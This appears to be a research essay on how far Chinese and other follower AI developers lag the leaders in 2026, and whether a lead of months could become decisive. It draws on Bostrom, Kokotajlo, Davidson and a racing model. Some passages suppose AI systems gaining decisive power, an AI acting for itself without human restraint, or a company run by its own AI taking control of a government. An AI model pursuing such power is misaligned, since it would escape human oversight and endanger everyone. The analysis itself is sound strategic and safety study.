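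A follower can sometimes match a leading company's model with far less training computation. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and xAI's Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶, or 86 times as many. Kimi came out 202 days later and scored 0.8 points higher on the ECI, but the intervals on the two scores almost coincide, so the result is best read as a tie.

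| Model | Release | Training operations | ECI, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | 25 July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

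The Qwen model is strong evidence that training did not become 86 times as efficient in half a year. Alibaba released it 16 days after Grok 4 and used about a hundredth as many training operations, yet it scored less than two points lower. So most of the difference in efficiency already existed in July 2025.

Grok 4 seems to have used an exceptional amount of computing power for its score, if Epoch AI's speculative figure is roughly right. GPT-5 came out a month later and scored higher with about an eighth of the operations. Compared with GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 used about one eleventh of the operations, came out almost six months later and scored nearly two points lower. That is still impressive, but much less so than the comparison with Grok 4 suggests.

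DeepSeek's models give a cleaner measure of how much training methods improved, because their training compute barely changed. From May to December 2025, DeepSeek's score rose by 4.3 points while the number of operations used in training rose by only 5%. That is about 8 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Better methods and data, some of it perhaps distilled from other companies' models, therefore let DeepSeek improve at more than half the leaders' rate.

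These figures count only the operations used to train the model itself, so they don't show that Chinese developers can do without more chips. They leave out failed runs, the experiments the developer used to decide how to train the model, and the computing power another company used to build a model that served as a teacher. The leaders can also adopt the same efficient methods and apply them with ten times the computing power.

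### Training, experiments and users

AI developers use chips to run experiments on how to train a model, to train the final version, and to serve it to users.

Horinger's chips can in theory do 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second using 8-bit numbers. Suppose they achieve 15% of that in training, which often needs more precise arithmetic and leaves chips waiting for data part of the time. They could then do the arithmetic for the final training of Kimi K2.5 in about three days, GPT-5 in about a month and Grok 4 in eight months. On this rough calculation, a single Chinese site has enough computing power for the final training of a model like GPT-5, and the chips are free for other work afterwards.

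Experiments already take more of MiniMax's and Z.ai's computing power than final training does, and unlike final training, they have no set end. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, so it helps to have more chips, which let a developer test more ideas at once or test them on models closer to full size.

Serving more users and generating more tokens takes more computing power, and agents that work for hours use many tokens. A developer that is short of chips has to limit use, raise prices or make people wait. Publishing a model's weights partly relieves the shortage, because hosting companies and customers then supply the chips.

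A hypothetical example shows why the shortage mostly limits experiments and service to users. Suppose a leader has 100 units of computing power, a follower has 20, and each uses 10 on a final training run. The leader has 90 units left and the follower has 10. The follower has a fifth of the leader's total computing power but only a ninth as much for everything else.

Reinforcement learning weakens this distinction between training and the other uses, because the model generates trial answers during training, which is much the same work as answering users. As developers do more of this kind of training, a chip shortage will affect training more than it used to.

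DeepSeek's plans suggest that it urgently needs more computing power to serve users. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre and use them all to serve users, not for training. The chips would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, roughly what Horinger has today. The site could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

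A shortage of chips for serving users also limits income. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Lower prices and weaker models probably explain part of that difference too. The lower income leaves these companies with less money to buy more chips.

### Export controls and Huawei's chips in late 2026

American export controls cause much of the shortage. They bar Nvidia from selling its most capable chips in China and prevent Chinese manufacturers from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Epoch AI expects that through 2030, SMIC, which makes processors for Huawei, will fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips.

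Huawei therefore makes fewer chips than Nvidia, and weaker ones. These are Epoch AI's estimates for 2026:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and will produce 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Together, these gaps would reduce Huawei's output to about 1% of Nvidia's. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply, on top of that supply, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

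Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when they run models for users. Generating an answer token by token depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate. Epoch AI assumes Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. At that price, it matches Nvidia's $40,000 B300 in memory speed per dollar but provides less than a third as much arithmetic per dollar. This fits DeepSeek's plan to use Huawei chips only to run models for users.

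Software is another obstacle to training on Chinese chips. Epoch AI describes the chips' software as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. The delivery company Meituan, however, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats it as an open question whether that claim is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are already good enough to train large models, and the main problem is how few of them there are.

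Huawei has shelved the worldwide launch of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds what it can make, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). DeepSeek's planned order alone equals half of the roughly 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Chinese companies can also use Western chips outside China. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that renting them through foreign cloud services was generally permitted. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a Chinese company can even legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. A count of the chips inside China therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

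Nanos and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, also say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, about five times the capacity of Horinger's four AI buildings. As part of their evidence, they cite trade records in which the value of servers China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports sending to China. Some of this mismatch has other explanations, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it went first, and the category includes ordinary servers. But servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they were AI servers.

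By December 2026 the smuggling routes were narrowing. The US government issued an interim export rule on 19 November, and Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

Looser American export controls could also ease the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that supports keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028. An H200 has about the same rated computing power as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for 2026.

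### Whether the gap has to widen

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones, and many people expect the gap in ability to grow as a result. Brookings reports that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. The Council on Foreign Relations says China's shortage of computing power will get worse because its need is growing exponentially. Anthropic forecasts a long American lead, but that forecast depends partly on tighter chip controls. It expects looser controls to leave China close to the frontier.

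The record so far is a good reason to doubt that the gap will widen quickly. The leaders have had several times as much computing power for years, yet the lag has stayed at months. If gains in ability require multiplying computing power, a simple formula shows why. Suppose that every tenfold increase adds A points to a model's score and that both sides use equally good methods. A leader with R times as much computing power is then ahead by

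score gap = A × log₁₀(R)

If the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's stays the same, so does the gap, however much both sides spend. If a tenfold advantage gives a gap of 8 points, a twentyfold advantage would give 10.4 points (8 × log₁₀ 20) and a hundredfold advantage 16. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, those gaps equal lags of about seven, nine and fourteen months. On this reasoning, diverging budgets would widen the gap, but much more slowly than the budgets diverge.

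The formula leaves out copying, which helps followers. It also leaves out the extra experiments that leaders can run with more chips, which help them find better methods first. The formula would also fail if AI systems could turn more chips directly into faster research.

The gap may also have stayed stable partly because Chinese developers had supplies that are now running out. A teardown of Huawei's leading chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of such parts in 2026. Chinese developers have also trained on Nvidia chips that may become harder to get. New chips take months to install and models take months to train, so a shortage that worsened in late 2026 would not affect scores until 2027.

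If the controls hold, the gap therefore seems more likely to widen modestly than to stay steady or grow rapidly. The widening will be hard to detect at first, because each doubling of the leaders' advantage would add two months to the gap, and two good indexes differ by more than that on the same model.

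## Whether a lead of months could become decisive

Most estimates for 2026 put followers four to eight months behind the leader. At the current pace, that means the leader's AI can handle software tasks roughly two to five times as long as those a follower's AI can handle. This is a large commercial advantage, but far from a decisive strategic advantage, which would allow complete world domination. The lead could become decisive only if AI sped up the leader's research much more than its followers' for a long time, and the leader turned better AI into military or economic power before rivals could respond. There is good evidence that AI already speeds up research, but little sign so far that it is widening the gap between the leaders and everyone else.

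### Bostrom's comparison of the lead with the takeoff

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that whether a lead becomes decisive depends on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, the leading project would almost certainly finish before the next one began, so even a small lead would be enough. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Several projects would go through it at the same time, and none would get far enough ahead to overpower the others. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years and could have either outcome.

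A lag of several months therefore matters most in a moderate takeoff, and OpenAI's plans imply one. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher 18 months later, by March 2028. A follower four months behind would have its own intern by January 2027, more than a year before OpenAI's target date for the researcher.

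To judge how large a lead to expect, Bostrom drew up a table of past technology races. The dates of the first tests, flights and deployments give these lags for five of the technologies in it:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
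| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

These lags depend on the choice of threshold, just as AI lags do. The first Soviet in space orbited the Earth, but the first American, 23 days later, did not. If the threshold is reaching orbit, the lag is ten months. The Soviet fusion bomb of 1953 was a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable bomb until November 1955.

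The AI lags of 2026, at several months, are well within the range of these races. None of the five leads resulted in domination, but the fission bomb was the only one of the five technologies that could have given its owner that kind of power.

### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not become domination

For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not dominate the world partly because it had very few of them, about a dozen in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. The Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army and its most productive territory in 1941, and it had a large army in the middle of Europe. A few dozen bombs might not have defeated it. By the time the American arsenal was large, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

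American leaders also did not know how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one within weeks. A leading AI developer has the same problem, because it cannot know how long its lead will last until followers catch up.

The United States also had little will to use its monopoly. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have handed nuclear technology over to an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom warns against reading too much into American restraint. People hold back because they doubt their chances, fear losses, have moral objections or can't agree among themselves. An AI system acting for itself might have none of these reasons. The nuclear case is therefore better evidence about what a democratic government would do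 with a lead than about what an AI system would do.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead in a slower takeoff

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a decisive advantage could arise without a very fast takeoff, contrary to what many people had concluded from Bostrom's argument. He accepted, for the sake of argument, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's forecast that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance that a single AI project would be able to take over the world at 30% or more.

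Kokotajlo proposed rating countries' military strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means about a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He argued that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, the lead needed should shrink in proportion, from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

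Some of the history supports his argument less than it seems to. Iron-hulled steamships did make the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, as he says, but France launched its first ocean-going ironclad in November 1859 and Britain launched a larger one thirteen months later. A new weapon can make every older one useless without giving its inventor a lasting advantage, because rivals with good shipyards soon build it too. To get 30 years ahead, a country has to keep its lead through a series of new weapons.

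According to Kokotajlo, a project could stay ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. Suppose 1,000 ideas are public, the leading project has access to 1,100 in total and the next one to 1,050, and each finds new ideas at 10% of its total per year. If both keep their discoveries secret, after a year the leader has 1,210 ideas and the follower has 1,155. The lead has grown from 50 ideas to 55, without the leader having to find more ideas than the rest of the world combined.

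Kokotajlo later described a mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in ideas can grow while the lead in time stays the same. In the example, the follower needs 5.7 months to find 50 ideas at its starting rate. A year later it works faster and finds 55 in the same time. He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, where the distance between them grows while the gap in time does not.

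Public discoveries reduce the leader's advantage. If the rest of the world publishes another 1,000 ideas in that year, both projects gain them. The leader is still 55 ideas ahead, but the follower now finds ideas almost twice as fast and needs only 3.1 months to close the gap. If a leader produces only a small part of the world's progress, its lead, measured in time, therefore shrinks as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo estimates that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

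It is unclear whether power comes from a lead in time or a lead in ideas, so the correction doesn't settle whether a lead of months could become decisive. When a reader suggested that the number of ideas might matter more, Kokotajlo replied that this might be right. A fleet with better guns wins the battle whether its enemy is three years or three months from having the same guns. Time matters because it determines how long the owner has to build and use the guns.

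### Hoarding, selling and leaking

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued the opposite, notably in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson expects progress in AI to come from many small improvements by many organisations, as it does in the rest of the economy. Those organisations sell to one another, hire one another's staff and copy what works. One of them could outgrow all the others only if it found an improvement that was both very large and very hard to copy, which rarely happens. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power. Today every developed country has electricity.

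Kokotajlo replies that whole economies leak more secrets than single companies do. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans over several decades. An AI company has fewer secrets and would need to protect them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still took four more years to build a bomb.

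AI companies in 2026 hide their training methods and even their models' reasoning, but they sell access to the models, and followers learn part of what they know through distillation, staff moves and published research. Selling access also pays for chips, so a company that stopped selling would need funding from a very patient investor or a government. Anthropic takes the leaks seriously, as its dealings with METR show. When METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

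So far, keeping discoveries secret has not kept any developer in the lead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replaced one another at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index five times in fifteen months. If one of them had a large stock of secret discoveries that made each later discovery easier, its lead should have lasted longer.

### What four or eight months mean in ability

METR's time horizons, the task lengths that models complete half the time, allow a rough conversion of lags into ability. As Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found, the longest time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. A lag of *m* months then corresponds to a factor of 2^(m/3.6):

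| Lag | Leader's time horizon compared with follower's | Follower's time horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 times | 18 hours |
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 5.8 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 times | 3.9 hours |

The 27 hours is the longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found for a public model on their new, harder tasks.

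The factors are sensitive to the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024 on its old set of tasks and every 89 days on a revised one. At 89 days, an eight-month lag is a factor of 6.7. The Epoch Capabilities Index suggests a smaller factor. Its frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and 5 points once corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so an eight-month lag would be a factor of 3.6.

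Being able to do tasks five times as long does not make an AI system five times as useful. If customers' jobs all take less than three hours, both models in the eight-month row will do most of them, but the leader's model may be the only one worth using for a valuable 20-hour job that can't be split up. The measured tasks are also mostly software work with answers that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. A time horizon two or five times as long is weak evidence of a lead in that kind of judgement.

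### A toy model of a growing lead

The conversion assumes that the lag stays constant. If AI speeds up research and the leader has better AI, the lead could grow. The toy model below uses invented numbers only to show how the assumptions interact.

Measure progress in months of ordinary progress, meaning what a developer would achieve in a month without help from AI. A leader starts *L* months ahead. Its AI multiplies its research speed by *a*, and a follower's AI multiplies the follower's speed by *b*. Then:

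lead after *t* months = L + (a − b) × t

If the leader starts four months ahead and triples its speed while the follower doubles its own, the lead after six months is 4 + (3 − 2) × 6 = 10 months of ordinary progress. If ordinary progress means one doubling of the time horizon every 3.6 months, the leader's time horizon has grown from 2.2 times the follower's to 6.9 times.

Published measurements would not reveal this. After six months, the leader has advanced by 18 months of ordinary progress. The follower started four months behind and has advanced by 12, so it is where the leader was after 2.7 months. The backward-looking lag is therefore 3.3 months, shorter than the original four, even though the lead in ability has more than doubled. During a period of rapid acceleration, a falling lag would not prove that followers were catching up, and the score gap would be the better warning sign.

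Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Change | Lead after six months, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|
| None (4 months ahead; speeds 3 and 2) | 10 |
| Leader starts level with the follower | 6 |
| Leader starts 8 months ahead | 14 |
| Leader's speed is 4 | 16 |
| Follower's speed is 3 | 4 |
| Copying closes a twelfth of the lead each month | 7 |
| Follower's speed rises to 3 when it reaches the leader's starting ability | 6 |

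The difference in speed matters most. A leader that starts level with its follower but stays faster ends up further ahead than one that starts four months ahead and then moves at the same pace. Each extra month of initial lead adds only one month to the final lead, whereas a speed advantage keeps adding to it for as long as it lasts. In the basic version, the leader is 16 months ahead after a year.

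The last row of the table is much less dramatic than the others and probably the most realistic. If the leader's research is faster because its AI is better, the follower should get the same boost once its own AI is as good. At double speed, the follower completes four months of ordinary progress in two months. By then the leader is six months ahead, and the lead stops growing. The lead can reach ten months only if the follower stays at the lower speed even after it has equally good AI, which could happen if it lacks enough chips to run its research agents.

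### When the same lag becomes a growing advantage

The leader could also keep getting faster, because each AI it built would speed up work on the next. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that this loop could run on software improvements alone, without more chips.

The loop accelerates if each improvement comes faster than the one before it. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The doublings would take 6, 4.8, 3.8 months and so on, and in theory infinitely many would fit into 30 months. If each one instead took 120% as long as the one before, progress would slow down even though AI was still helping with research.

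A constant lag has very different effects in the two cases. In the accelerating series, when a follower exactly four months behind on the same path sets out, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1.6. After the leader's first 24 months, the factor is about 5, and three months later it is about 14, although the lag is still four months. In Kokotajlo's comparison, these are cars whose acceleration keeps increasing. Real progress would run into limits well before 30 months, but a leader might need only a few months of such an advantage.

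Davidson has applied the same reasoning to whole economies. Two countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative sizes, but if growth keeps accelerating as AI and robots do more of the work, the country that starts earlier gets an ever larger share of the world's output. It might eventually outproduce everyone else without attacking anybody. This would require that other countries could not buy, copy or build the same technology, and the leader would give up a great deal of trade by refusing to sell it.

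Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better AI does more research work, more research work adds up to more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Given the latest evidence, he thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to think. He has changed his mind less about the second, because research also needs chips for experiments, and AI can't supply those by working harder. Progress has already roughly doubled in speed, mostly through extra work, so he rules out the view that extra work is useless without extra chips. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later. He concludes that acceleration "still could go either way". Even without it, he expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast.

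### How much AI speeds up research in late 2026

The best available measurement of the leader's speed is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI assistance explained most of the increase. The toy model's leader moves at triple speed, which is above METR's range for late 2026 and at the top of what Davidson expects from complete automation.

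METR had no comparison group, so it could not confidently separate the effect of AI assistance from other causes, such as reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for everybody in the same period. Epoch AI also found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

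OpenAI's agents help more with some tasks than with others. The company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that they completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the increase may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of the time at inference coding, which is writing the software that serves models to users.

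An average success rate is a poor guide to the overall speed-up because the slowest part of the work limits how fast the whole can go. If agents make half of the work ten times as fast and leave the other half unchanged, the whole takes 0.5 / 10 + 0.5 = 55% as long, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even doing their half instantly would only double the speed of research. OpenAI made this point in September, when it predicted that the tasks hardest to automate would take up a growing share of researchers' effort and that computing power might become a more important limit.

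The hardest task to automate at present seems to be deciding what to try. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's own authors then graded the results. Across two papers, the agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers is a very small sample, but Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also answers no, on early evidence from a different test at Epoch AI. OpenAI's staff give a more mixed account. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas the company asked about, but they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

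Nobody has published comparable measurements for followers, so the difference in speed, which matters most in the toy model, is unknown. One reason to expect a small difference is that a follower can do its research with any model it can buy or download, including the leaders' released models. The leaders keep an advantage in unreleased models and in the number of agents they can afford to run. By October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. At that rate, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million worth, which few followers could match, though running its own models costs a developer less than list price.

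Capability scores from 2026 allow a rough test of whether the leaders are pulling away. If leaders had progressed at 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 while followers stayed at the old pace, the lead would have grown by about eight months of ordinary progress by mid-July. That is more than 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 14 points a year. The gap averaged 7 points before October, so it should have reached about 16. It was actually 10.5 points on 15 July and 5.2 the next day, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. If the leaders did speed up that much, followers must have sped up too, by using AI, by copying, or because ideas had become easier to find.

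The test covers only released models, which is a real weakness. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer once its internal models are included. Some of that extra progress may not have reached the public index. However, there would have to be a lot of it for the true gap to be 16 points when the index shows 5 to 10.

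In the toy model, if the leader progresses at a rate of 1.9 and the follower at a guessed rate of 1.5, a four-month lead grows to 6.4 months after half a year and 8.8 months after a year. Followers would still be within reach of the leader.

### What domination would take besides better AI

No capability index measures the power to dominate other countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage. Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* lists some forms the military advantage could take, including swarms of advanced drones, decisive cyber weapons and weapons nobody has thought of yet. Developing any of these would require more than having the model with the best scores.

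Nuclear weapons are the most obvious obstacle to a decisive lead. The United States, Russia and China keep some of theirs on submarines or mobile launchers, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. A country that wanted to dominate the others would have to find nearly all of those weapons at once, disable the systems that control them, or shoot down almost every missile. AI could help with each task, but the attempt would also require sensors, interceptors and a great deal of testing, and a small failure would kill millions of people.

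A country also has to manufacture its weapons. A model ten months ahead might design a better drone in a day, but somebody must still get the materials, build the machines and train people or robots to run them. Kokotajlo's scaling from 30 years to a few months is weakest here, because the shorter figure assumes that technology in general moves 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. In 2026 software and mathematics move very quickly, but power stations, chip factories and shipyards still take years to build. Until AI speeds up that kind of work too, the lead a country would need is closer to Kokotajlo's three years than to his four months.

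Cyber weapons require the least physical construction, so a short lead could matter most for them. But the simulated networks that the newest models have taken over lacked three protections that a rival government would have: active defenders, AI systems a few months behind the attacker's, and the option of disconnecting what it can't protect. Breaking into a network is also easier than controlling it for long enough to win a war.

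These obstacles are much greater for a company than for a state. Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress speeds up, but he doubts that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replies that a company need not fight its government. It could gain control of the government from inside, through lobbying and political campaigns that AI has made far more effective, and the company might itself be controlled by AI systems it had built. This route requires almost no missiles or factories, and it depends on a lead over domestic opponents, who may have no advanced AI of their own. A follower four months behind in another country would do little to prevent it.

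Rivals might act before they knew whether a lead was decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and states care most about survival, then a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely. A government that expected to be helpless in a year would have a strong reason to sabotage or attack the leader's data centres now. To dominate, the leader would need to get far enough ahead before its rivals understood what was happening, or be strong enough already to survive their response.

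## What small and large gaps mean for safety

A small gap gives the leading developer less time for safety work and defenders less time to prepare for dangerous abilities. A small gap also makes it harder for one company, state or AI system to overpower the rest. The lags of 2026, mostly four to eight months, are long enough for urgent security repairs and a short delay in development, but not for the years of safety research that some researchers think necessary.

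### Why a leader with close rivals takes fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race to create the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

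Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore gains by cutting its precautions only if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

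Suppose the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7. The second team could then win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to it, and losing only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so it would cut its precautions and the leader would have to cut its own in response. The cuts stop when the leader's safety level is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, because winning and losing are then both worth 0.2 to the second team. The leader wins, with a 60% risk of disaster.

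The risk with other leads and enmities is:

| Lead (Δ) | Risk if e = 1 | Risk if e = 0.5 | Risk if e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. With e and µ both equal to 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. These averages would fall to 50% and 80% if no team knew any team's capability, including its own. Publishing gap measurements could therefore do some harm, though real developers already know a good deal about one another.

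These percentages are not forecasts, because the model doesn't convert Δ into months and assumes one race with one prize. In 2026, a company that came second could still sell its product and take the lead two months later. The model is more useful for showing which gap matters. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, often only days or weeks apart, so a lead of several months over Chinese developers doesn't make it safe for either of them to slow down alone.

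### Agreements to slow down together

Both teams in the example would gain by agreeing on complete safety. The leader's expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, along with shared discoveries and joint projects that reduce enmity. But the second team would be tempted to cheat, because if the leader kept its promise, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.8 and raise its expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.8. Someone would therefore need to check that both teams keep to the agreement.

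American developers have shown that they can agree in principle. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. By December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

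*We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes that companies give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that others can verify the companies' promises. It also says that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, which companies could raise only after proving their safeguards. According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, their plan has no role for government and no means of enforcement.

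Companies have also slowed down without a binding agreement, which is evidence against a strict reading of the racing model. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed the main training run for its next model by six weeks. Such steps may have little effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because its other research continued.

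### What defenders can do before an ability spreads

AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months and describes it as preparation time for defenders. That time ends when someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as today's closed ones, because others can then remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

Defenders' time to prepare starts when they get access to a capable model, not when a company finishes building it. Selected organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, about four months before the open-weight GLM-5.3 reached roughly the same level. Defenders who had to wait for the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June had about two months.

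Four months is enough to find and fix many software flaws. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives a company 90 days to issue a fix before publishing the details. A 2019 US directive gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. Browsers and phones can install most fixes automatically, and a company can back up its data or require stronger logins within weeks.

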